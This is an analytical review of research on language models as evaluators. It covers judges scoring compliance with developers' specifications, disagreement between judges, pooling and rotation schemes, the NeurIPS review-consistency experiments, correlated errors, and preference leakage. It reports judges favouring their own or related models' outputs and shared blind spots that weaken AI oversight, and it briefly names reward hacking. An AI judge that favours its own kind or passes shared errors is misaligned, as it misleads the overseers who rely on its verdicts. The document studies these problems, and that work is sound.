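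The test's results are hard for developers to dispute. If Claude gave OpenAI's model a low score, OpenAI could reply that Claude misreads OpenAI's rules. It can't make that objection when GPT-4.1 rates its own outputs as breaking them. If those ratings are wrong, OpenAI's model cannot apply OpenAI's rules as a judge, which is also a problem for OpenAI. And if judges tend to favour their own outputs, the scores should be too high, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

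Ahmed and colleagues used 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and 23 rules that Google DeepMind wrote for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in 2022. They ran the audit in two stages:

1. **Writing the tests.** For each statement, a test maker proposed scenarios and wrote prompts to probe whether a model would comply. A candidate answered the prompts, a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the test maker used the scores to choose its next scenarios. GPT-4.1 played all three roles. After three rounds, the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to draw out both good and bad answers, for a total of 2,360. They checked a small random sample by hand.
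2. **Running the audit.** Sixteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba answered the prompts. The judge saw the relevant statement with examples of good and bad answers, and decided whether each response complied.

When each developer's model judged its own answers against that developer's rules, Anthropic's model scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64, where 1 means that every answer complied. Even by their own judgment, the models broke the rules in roughly a fifth to a third of the tests.

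Each model faced different rules, so these scores do not rank the three companies by how well their models behave. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because Ahmed and colleagues tested a Gemini model against the Sparrow rules, which Google DeepMind wrote for a different system. OpenAI's test may also have been harder, because the search for prompts was adjusted in response to GPT-4.1's own failures. The scores do not estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for prompts that would produce some violations.

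The models are also old now. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 audit that used an automated agent to provoke violations, found that the violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The rate on OpenAI's specification fell from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2. These rates can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores because the methods differ too much.

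OpenAI itself now publishes a test of this kind, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced in March 2026 in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. In an example run in the documentation for *model spec evals*, GPT-5 grades 62.2 percent of the older GPT-4o-mini's answers as compliant.

### What three judges add

Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the verdicts of three judges, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and report that the averages were not very different from the scores each developer's model gave itself. This is some evidence against large favouritism, because Anthropic's score should have dropped noticeably if Claude had been passing many of its own answers that the other judges failed.

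The comparison could miss smaller favouritism, because the developer's own judge still supplies a third of the average. If that judge adds 0.06 to its own model's score and the other two add nothing, the average is still 0.02 too high, so using the average instead of that judge's score lowers the result by only 0.04. The researchers found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini slightly favoured their own answers under their own developers' rules. They also found that two judges' scores for the same model could differ by more than 0.09, about half the gap between Anthropic's score and Google's.

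Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all three judges make. To look for such errors, Ahmed and colleagues asked three people to mark 60 answers. Cohen's kappa between pairs of people was 0.23, −0.02 and 0.01. The judges agreed with each person about as well as the other people did, or slightly better, but the people agreed little beyond chance. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the kappa paradox, since most answers complied. Even so, there is little evidence that either the people or the judges could recognise the same violations.

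### The CPR case

One of OpenAI's rules required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm. The same rule required it to avoid advice that could cause injury if followed improperly, to add a disclaimer about its lack of expertise, and to give only generic advice.

In one test prompt, a user's friend had swallowed water and was unconscious beside a pool. An ambulance was on its way, nobody else there knew CPR, and the user asked for detailed steps. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all gave them. All three judges marked every answer as a violation because it contained detailed instructions and its disclaimers were too weak.

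Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the narrow wording of the rule and missed its intent, and that the low scores on this rule are misleading. They seem right about the scores, but it is less clear that the judges were at fault. The rule does ask for generic advice, and a bystander who follows CPR instructions badly can injure someone. A careful human reader who had to apply the text as written might have reached the same verdict. Using judges from three different developers did not help, because they were all given the same badly worded rule.

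OpenAI's rule on refusals produced a more ordinary kind of failure. The rule called for a brief apology and statement of inability, with no preaching. When asked for a phishing message, GPT-4.1 refused in one short sentence and passed. Claude and Gemini also refused but explained why the request was harmful, and all three judges failed them. The verdicts were easy to reach and probably correct, but they show only that Claude and Gemini do not follow OpenAI's preferred style. Nobody tested whether users are better off with the shorter refusal.

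### One document, three readings

Judges given the same document may still apply different standards. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. They gave the complete OpenAI Model Spec to three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 (an OpenAI model) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it.

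Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 percent as violations or unclear cases, o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini flagged 36.5 percent. Agreement among the three judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. The flag rates and the agreement rates together show how often each judge flagged an answer that another passed.

| Pair of judges | Agree | Only the first flags | Only the second flags |
|---|---|---|---|
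| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

Claude's greater strictness explains part of the disagreement, but o3 and Gemini were almost equally strict and still disagreed on 23 percent of the answers. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often on everyday ones.

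Zhang and colleagues read cases of disagreement and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules and few from simple oversights. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the candidate supplied it. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the rule on factual accuracy. In another, a candidate refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal as a conscientious objection, while Claude cited a rule that lets users transform their own material.

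Disagreements between judges show the developer where its rules are unclear. Training all the judges to give one answer would hide the unclear rules unless someone first decided which answer was right.

Failures can also reveal a fault in the rules. By majority vote of the judges, all five OpenAI models failed on 1.1 percent of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1 percent of requests where the models' answers differed strongly. If very different answers to the same request all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. Zhang and colleagues found requests with both risky and legitimate uses where helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

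### Conformity and quality

An evaluator that shares a system's standard can check whether the system's work follows that standard as the evaluator reads it, but not whether the standard is good. This check is useful to a developer testing whether training worked, or to a regulator holding a company to its published promises.

Judging conformity can also miss differences in quality that the standard does not mention. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused, but the judges passed them all. A developer who used only these verdicts to choose between the models would have no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

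Developers do not treat their own standards as final. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that the company revises as it learns from real use and public feedback. A test of whether a system conforms to the standard cannot supply that kind of evidence, and it could not show whether people in an emergency do better with detailed CPR instructions or with a disclaimer.

Whether a shared standard biases a score therefore depends on what "true quality" means in the five-part model. The three judges in the CPR case may have made no error if it means conformity to OpenAI's rule. But if it means how well the answer helps the person beside the pool, all three made the same error, and their agreement came from a shared bias.

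## The case for a larger or rotating pool of evaluators

The score an answer receives depends partly on which model judges it. Zhu and colleagues had five models grade the same answers to MT-Bench questions out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, an average of 5.99, while Qwen gave itself 8.02. Averaging the scores of several judges is a natural remedy if some are harsh, some are lenient and some favour their own work. Assigning judges at random or in rotation also keeps one candidate from getting all the harsh ones.

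The differences between judges are large enough to be worth removing. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, the choice of judge explained 16.7 percent of the variation in scores, more than anything except the essays themselves. Sunkavalli also made five comparisons between an older model and a newer one from the same company, and strictness changed in all five, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. A researcher therefore can't measure one judge's strictness once and keep using the same correction.

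### The 2024 jury proposal

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Cohere, is the best-known early argument for a panel. It proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model graded independently, and the researchers took a majority vote for right-or-wrong verdicts and an average for scores from 1 to 5.

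In the main test, the judges decided whether a candidate's answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. Cohere's annotators made the same decisions, and the researchers measured each judge's agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa.

| Set of questions | GPT-4 | Best single juror | Jury of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
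| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but it was hardly better than its own best member. GPT-4 did badly on Natural Questions partly because of its instructions. When the researchers told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The jury was still more practical, because the best juror varied between sets and a researcher without human labels would not know which one to pick. The jury also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at 2024 prices.

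Verga and colleagues also tested for favouritism by measuring the gap between each candidate's accuracy as scored by a judge and as scored by people. On a harder set of questions, the standard deviation of these gaps across candidates was 2.2 percentage points for the jury and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. This is good evidence that the jury treated candidates more evenly, since the comparison was with human labels. However, the standard deviation does not capture bias that affects all candidates equally, and would be zero if the jury had overrated every candidate by ten points.

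### Rotating the judges

Running every judge on every answer is expensive. Zhu and colleagues designed CyclicJudge to get most of the benefit of a panel for the price of one judge. They start with a formula for the variance of a candidate's average score, which measures how much that average would change if someone reran the evaluation with different questions, answers and judges:

**variance = S/n + G/(nm) + R/(nmK) + (J/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)**

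Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of answers the candidate gives to each, and K is the number of judges, drawn from a pool of P, who grade every answer. S is the variance in scores between questions, G is the variance between answers to the same question, and R is the remaining noise. J is the variance of the judges' offsets, calculated separately for each candidate.

Adding questions shrinks the parts of the formula that contain S, G and R, but not the part that contains J, because a strict judge stays strict however many questions it scores. Only adding judges shrinks that part. The factor (P − K)/(P − 1) appears because the offsets sum to zero across the pool. It equals 1 when a researcher uses one judge and 0 when they use the whole pool.

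For Llama 3.3 70B as a candidate on MT-Bench, J was 0.503. With a pool of five judges, the offset term is:

| Judges used | Offset term | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.503 / 1) × (4/4) = 0.503 | 0.71 points |
| 3 | (0.503 / 3) × (2/4) = 0.084 | 0.29 points |
| 5 | (0.503 / 5) × (0/4) = 0 | 0 |

With one judge and one answer to each of the 80 questions, the other three terms add up to 0.028. The choice of judge therefore accounts for about 95 percent of the variance.

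Suppose the budget allows five judge calls per question. The researcher could have all five judges grade one answer, which cancels the offsets but leaves the result dependent on that particular answer. The researcher could instead collect five answers from the candidate and send each to a randomly chosen judge. This covers more answers, but some judges will grade more often than others by chance. CyclicJudge also uses five answers but gives one to each judge, which cancels the offsets. With only one call per question, the judges take turns across the questions. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the questions first because one judge might otherwise keep getting the same kind.

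They tested these methods with five models that served as both judges and candidates: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each candidate answered every MT-Bench question ten times, and all five judges graded every answer. They then drew 5,000 random subsets of these scores for each method and counted how often the top-ranked candidate differed from the winner in the full data. The table gives the results for five calls per question, along with the variance for Llama as a candidate. This variance is calculated from the published components and excludes the part due to the choice of questions.

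| Method | Variance for Llama | Top rank changed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.506 | 51.3% |
| Random judge for each answer | 0.0047 | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.0058 | 27.2% |
| Rotation | 0.0034 | 20.0% |

The variance falls about a hundredfold when the researcher stops relying on one judge, but the ranking improves much less. A judge that is strict with every candidate lowers all the scores together, and this part of its offset does not affect the ranking. The two leading candidates were also almost tied, with pool averages of 8.75 for Gemini and 8.72 for GPT-5.2, so a very small error could swap them.

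With 50 calls per question, the top rank changed in 0.2 percent of subsets under rotation, 2.5 percent with all five judges, 6.7 percent with random assignment and about half with a single judge. On MindEval, the test of simulated mental-health support, the winner changed about 20 percent of the time with a single judge and never with any of the multi-judge methods. Rotation is clearly better than a single judge for the same number of calls. Its advantage over random assignment matters mainly when candidates are close and few calls are available.

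### What every assignment leaves in place

The winner in the full data was the candidate that the five judges ranked first on average. Nobody checked whether it gave the best answers. A rate of 20.0 percent therefore means that rotation gave a different winner from the full pool in one in five subsets, and the full pool's winner may be wrong.

A short proof shows why assigning the judges differently can't correct the pool. Take one candidate and call the pool's average error on it c. Each judge's own error is then c plus a difference, d, and the differences sum to zero across the pool because c is their average. Let w₁ be the share of the answers that judge 1 grades, w₂ the share that judge 2 grades, and so on. Without noise, the candidate's score is

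score = quality + w₁(c + d₁) + w₂(c + d₂) + …

The shares add up to 1, so this simplifies to

score = quality + c + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …).

Only the term in brackets depends on which evaluator grades which candidate. Rotation makes this term zero by equalizing the shares, and random assignment makes it zero on average. In both cases the score is quality + c, where c contains the common bias and the pool's average relatedness bias toward the candidate.

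If the whole pool is too lenient, giving more of the work to its harshest judge would bring the score closer to the truth. But a researcher can't tell from the pool's scores alone whether it is too lenient. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about errors that vary from answer to answer. Judges that share such an error may disagree very little, and identifying it requires outside information or further assumptions about how the errors behave.

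Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe checking the pool against people or experts as complementary work.

In the earlier example, candidate A is better than candidate B, but the judges' shared errors bring the pool averages to 7.5 for A and 7.7 for B. Suppose the five judges have offsets of −0.8, −0.4, 0, +0.4 and +0.8, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the chance that B ranks ahead of A.

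| Scores per candidate | Random judge for each score | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 74% |
| 20 | 80% | 90% |
| 100 | 97% | 99.8% |

The pool wrongly ranks B first, and adding scores makes that result more certain. Rotation does this with fewer scores than random assignment. With random assignment, the rate at which the top rank changes would fall from 34 percent to 3 percent as the number of scores rose from 5 to 100, which would look like an improvement by Zhu and colleagues' measure of stability.

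### Changing who is in the pool

Bringing in different judges can change c, though reassigning the existing ones can't. In the example, every judge gives B an extra 0.6 for its familiar style. If half the judges had no such preference, B's average bonus would fall to 0.3 and A would win, 7.5 to 7.4. A would win as long as more than a third of the judges lacked the preference. This is the better argument for a varied pool, but it depends on the new judges having different errors from the old ones.

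In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared panels drawn from four families of open models with a reference panel that gave each family equal weight. Changing the makeup of the panel changed 18.5 percent of the pairwise outcomes. The pool's average is therefore not a neutral reference point, since another reasonable choice of judges would have given a different average.

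A balanced pool can still be unfair to candidates that have no judge in it. In the CyclicJudge experiment, every candidate was also one of the five judges. If each judge added 0.4 points to its own answers, every candidate's average would rise by 0.08 and the ranking would not change. A sixth candidate from outside the pool would not get that increase, which is larger than the 0.03-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2.

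New judges also add less when they resemble the existing ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent evaluators a panel is worth:

**effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

A panel of k evaluators whose biases have correlation ρ reduces bias only as much as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent evaluators would. For twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9, that is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.9) = 1.1. The noise in their average falls to 29 percent of a single evaluator's, so the average looks precise while remaining almost as biased as one member. The formula covers only the biases that vary between evaluators. Adding evaluators does not reduce a constant error that they all share.

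*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. Even unanimous verdicts can be weak evidence. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), twelve judges graded pairs of answers that a human voter had also judged. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. People also disagree with each other, so some of that gap must come from noise in the human votes rather than from errors the judges share.

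### Pulling judges toward the consensus

A researcher can also try to correct each judge by using the others as a guide. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairwise comparisons without human labels. It rates candidates with Elo, a chess rating system in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is surprising. Normally, a fixed number sets the largest possible change. In UDA, a small neural network chooses that number for each comparison and replaces the judge's win or loss with a fraction.

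The network bases its choice on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer. A close match with the judge's own answer may indicate self-preference. The researchers train it to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' unadjusted ratings.

They trained it on 450,000 comparisons in which ten models were both judges and candidates, then applied it to 100 new questions with human labels. The spread between judges' ratings fell by 63.4 percent, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Judges had rated their own answers between 21 percent lower and 56 percent higher than the other judges did, and after the adjustment this range narrowed to between 15 percent lower and 4 percent higher.

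These results support pooling, because adjusting the judges' ratings toward the consensus brought them closer to human ratings on average. But simply averaging the ten judges' unadjusted ratings gave a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than the average correlation for the adjusted judges. A researcher who already has ratings from all ten judges would do better to average them. UDA could be more useful for someone who has trained the network and can then run only one or two judges.

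Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. In their simplified model of the method, each judge's error moves part of the way toward the group's average error, which reduces the total error only when judges err in opposite directions. Suppose three judges overrate a candidate by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points. Moving each error halfway to the average gives 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. The judges now agree more closely, but their total error is still 1.5. If their errors had been −0.3, 0 and +0.3, the same step would have cut the total from 0.6 to 0.3.

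Zhang and colleagues also retrained the network without the information about the judge's own answer. The spread between judges fell by 66.2 percent, slightly more than before, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, well below the 0.651 that the judges had with no adjustment. The researchers call this a "false consensus", and they could detect it only because they had human labels for the test questions.

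*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from shared errors using the way judges' scores rise and fall together. If several judges give long answers higher scores, their scores will move together because of both quality and length, and the method estimates both patterns. Across 12 public benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8 percent compared with existing ways of combining judges' scores.

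It is hard to tell which pattern in the judges' scores reflects quality. For ordinary numerical scores, Zhao and colleagues assume that it is the strongest pattern the judges share. That is reasonable when judges are mostly accurate, but if length influenced them more than quality did, the method would label length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption is in doubt. The method would not detect a constant error, such as half a point too much for every answer, because such an error doesn't change how the scores vary.

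### Two committees from one pool

The largest experiments on reassigning human evaluators took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its organisers twice sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees to see how often their decisions matched.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers into two groups at random, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Of the 170 papers they chose, 166 completed the process.

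| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 percent. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 repeat, by which time the conference had more than 9,000 submissions. The organisers made a new random split of reviewers for each duplicated paper and did not tell the committees about the experiment. Authors knew they had two sets of reviews and had to answer each separately.

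The 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35.1 percent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 percent. The disagreement rate counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them, it is 26.6 percent. Cohen's kappa for the decisions to accept or not was about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021, so the process was not very consistent in either year, but it was no less so after years of rapid growth.

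Much of the disagreement came from borderline papers. When the organisers asked the chairs of papers with conflicting decisions what had happened, the chairs said in 48 percent of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Anyone who saw only one of those committees would have had good reason to think the decision was clear.

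Some of the inconsistency may have come from the experiment itself. Authors sometimes put more work into answering the committee that gave them higher scores, which could have pushed the decisions further apart.

Both experiments measure how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper happens to get, but they can't detect errors that all the reviewers share. If every reviewer in the field overrates papers with complicated mathematics by one point, both committees will too, and comparing their scores won't reveal the error. The committees would also agree more often, because they would be responding to the same irrelevant feature. The organisers could detect a shared error only if the two groups of reviewers differed in some relevant way, for example if only one group could see the authors' names.

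Cortes and Lawrence similarly point out that if both committees accepted papers according to how many references they contained, their decisions would be perfectly consistent and still wrong. The statistical model they used to correct for strict and lenient reviewers has the same problem. It divides each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's offset and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Quality is defined as the part of the score that all reviewers share, so a shared preference for complicated mathematics would count as quality. In the fitted model, offsets explained only about 9 percent of the variance in scores, and shared quality and individual opinion explained almost equal shares of the rest.

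They also argue for variety on grounds that don't depend on averaging. Since some decisions will be wrong in any case, inconsistent errors may be better, because then no type of paper is rejected every time. An author with an unusual paper can submit it elsewhere and may get more sympathetic reviewers, whereas resubmitting would not help if all reviewers shared the same prejudice. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues.

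About seven years after the 2014 reviews, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to find out whether the scores predicted anything beyond other reviewers' scores. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Even so, the citation counts gave evidence about the reviewers' judgment that a third committee from the same pool could not have.

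## The case that shared training calls for an outside check

A model learns mistakes as well as skills from training. If a judge and a candidate both learned the same falsehood, the judge will probably pass the candidate's false answer. On the third view of shared standards, adding judges with similar training does not solve this problem. Keeping the candidate's own model off the panel doesn't either, because other models may have learned the same falsehood. Someone has to compare the verdicts with labels or outcomes that did not come from that training.

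### How shared errors raise a score

Suppose a judge answers every question itself and passes any answer that matches its own. The judge is right on 80 percent of the questions, the system it evaluates is right on 60 percent, and both are wrong on 18 percent.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| **Judge wrong** | 2% | 18% | 20% |
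| **Total** | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The judge passes the 58 percent that it and the candidate both got right. It also passes any of the 18 percent that both got wrong if they gave the same answer. If their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, this adds 0.60 × 18 = 10.8 points, and the candidate scores 68.8 percent. If they match 97 percent of the time, the candidate scores 75.5 percent.

If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent of the questions and both right on 48 percent. With the same 60 percent rate of matching wrong answers, the candidate would score 52.8 percent, which is below its actual accuracy. The judge therefore scores a candidate too high if it shares the judge's mistakes and too low if it doesn't. A rival with 65 percent accuracy and independent errors would score 56.2 percent, more than 12 points below the weaker candidate that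 shares the judge's mistakes.

For a judge of this kind,

**score − accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where only the judge is wrong**

The first term can't be larger than the judge's error rate, so a judge that is right 98 percent of the time can raise a score by at most 2 points. But a researcher can't work out the error rate from the judge's verdicts alone. With the correct answers to a random sample of 200 questions, the researcher could estimate the inflation to within about 5 points, which is enough to detect the 8.8-point inflation in the example.

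### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One was Stanford's Helm, with 71 models, and the other came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, with 349. When two models on Helm both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

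The pair at 97 percent were two of Meta's Llama models, one probably derived from the other. More surprisingly, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Choosing one to judge the other because it came from a different company would have helped very little.

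Kim and colleagues also estimated which model characteristics were associated with shared errors. On Helm, having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate rose by 13.5 points. Relatedness mattered more in the Hugging Face results, where having the same developer added 6.6 points and having the same base architecture added 7.6, compared with 5.0 for higher accuracy. Excluding related judges should therefore help, but how much depends on the models.

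To test how this affects evaluation, the researchers used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and scored the other models by whether their answers matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially some from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. In the earlier example, suppose a second candidate is right on 90 percent of the questions, and it and the judge are both wrong on 8 percent. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 percent of the questions they both miss, as before, the candidate would score 82.8 percent. The true gap between the two candidates is 30 points, but the gap between their scores would be only 14.

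The underrating occurs because a judge that marks by matching fails every correct answer that differs from its own. A judge that reads the answers might recognise one that is better than it would have given. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the scores against known answers separately for each pair of judge and candidate.

### Similarity and the scores judges give

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the answers. They first devised a measure of how similar two models are, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but allows for each model's accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

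A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For a question with options a, b, c and so on, that is

p₁(a)p₂(a) + p₁(b)p₂(b) + p₁(c)p₂(c) + …

averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If r₁ and r₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options,

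**expected = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)/(k − 1)**

**CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)**

The second term of the expected agreement is calculated as if unrelated models' errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose each question in the example above has four options and each model puts all its probability on one. Observed agreement is 0.688 and expected agreement is 0.48 + 0.08/3 = 0.507, so CAPA is 0.37. It rises to 0.50 if the models give the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions they both miss.

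Goel and colleagues chose 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, that also make sense without the answer options. Thirty-nine models answered each question with and without the options. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA scores, which measure how similar two models are. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the share of its answers that the judge marked right averaged 0.84.

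Ability could explain much of that correlation, because a more accurate candidate deserves more passes and also tends to be more similar to a capable judge. Controlling for the candidates' accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for all nine judges. Similarity therefore accounted for roughly 12 to 42 percent of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained. The largest Llama and Qwen judges had lower correlations than the smallest ones, but a larger Gemma judge's correlation was no lower than a smaller one's.

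A judge can rank two models in the wrong order. Qwen2.5 72B passed 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51 percent of the time.

These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say they do not establish cause. Showing cause would require making a candidate less similar to a judge without making it worse. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers.

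### Candidates that learned from the judge

The preference leakage experiments come closer to testing cause because Li and colleagues themselves created the relationships between the judges and the models they judged. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The copies of each model started out identical, so any difference between them came from the training answers. Pairs of these trained copies then answered 500 questions from one benchmark and 805 from another, and the models that had supplied their training answers judged which copy did better.

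The preference leakage score compares the win rate that a teacher, acting as judge, gives its own student with the average win rate that the two teachers give that student. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60 percent and the other teacher's student 40 percent, each student's average is 50 percent and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20 percent.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
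|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only the difference between the two judges, so the scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama do not prove that these judges were fair. If both had preferred GPT-4o's student by the same amount, the score would also have been zero.

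None of the candidates was a judge's own model, so a rule against self-judging would have allowed all of these comparisons. The researchers also varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Source of the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
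| A student of the judge, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but another series | 2.8% |

The judge's preferences remained almost intact when they passed through one student to another. The score also depended on how the students learned from the teachers. It was 5.2 percent when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students trained on those choices, and −2.7 percent when the students only saw four of a teacher's answers in their prompts.

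The students partly picked up style. In a later test, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping their content, and the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was also weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and programming. So this experiment mostly shows inherited preferences, whereas Kim and colleagues measured wrong answers that models inherited or shared. Both raise a candidate's score, but better factual knowledge would correct only the wrong answers.

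### Why the relationship is hard to detect

Judges could not reliably tell whether an answer came from their own student. When Li and colleagues asked, the judges were right between 41 and 53 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. BERT, a much smaller model, learned to tell three students' answers apart with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The students' answers therefore carried traces of their teachers, but training such a detector requires examples from models whose training history is known.

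The researchers also varied the amount of shared data, mixing a teacher's answers with other text so that the answers made up between 10 and 70 percent of the training set. The score rose with the proportion, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Undisclosed training data adds to the difficulty. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, from different companies, favoured each other's image captions, but could not determine whether shared training data or similar designs were the cause. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge to produce training labels and another for evaluation. It calls this "leakage-free" but acknowledges that the term does not cover the text the models were first trained on.

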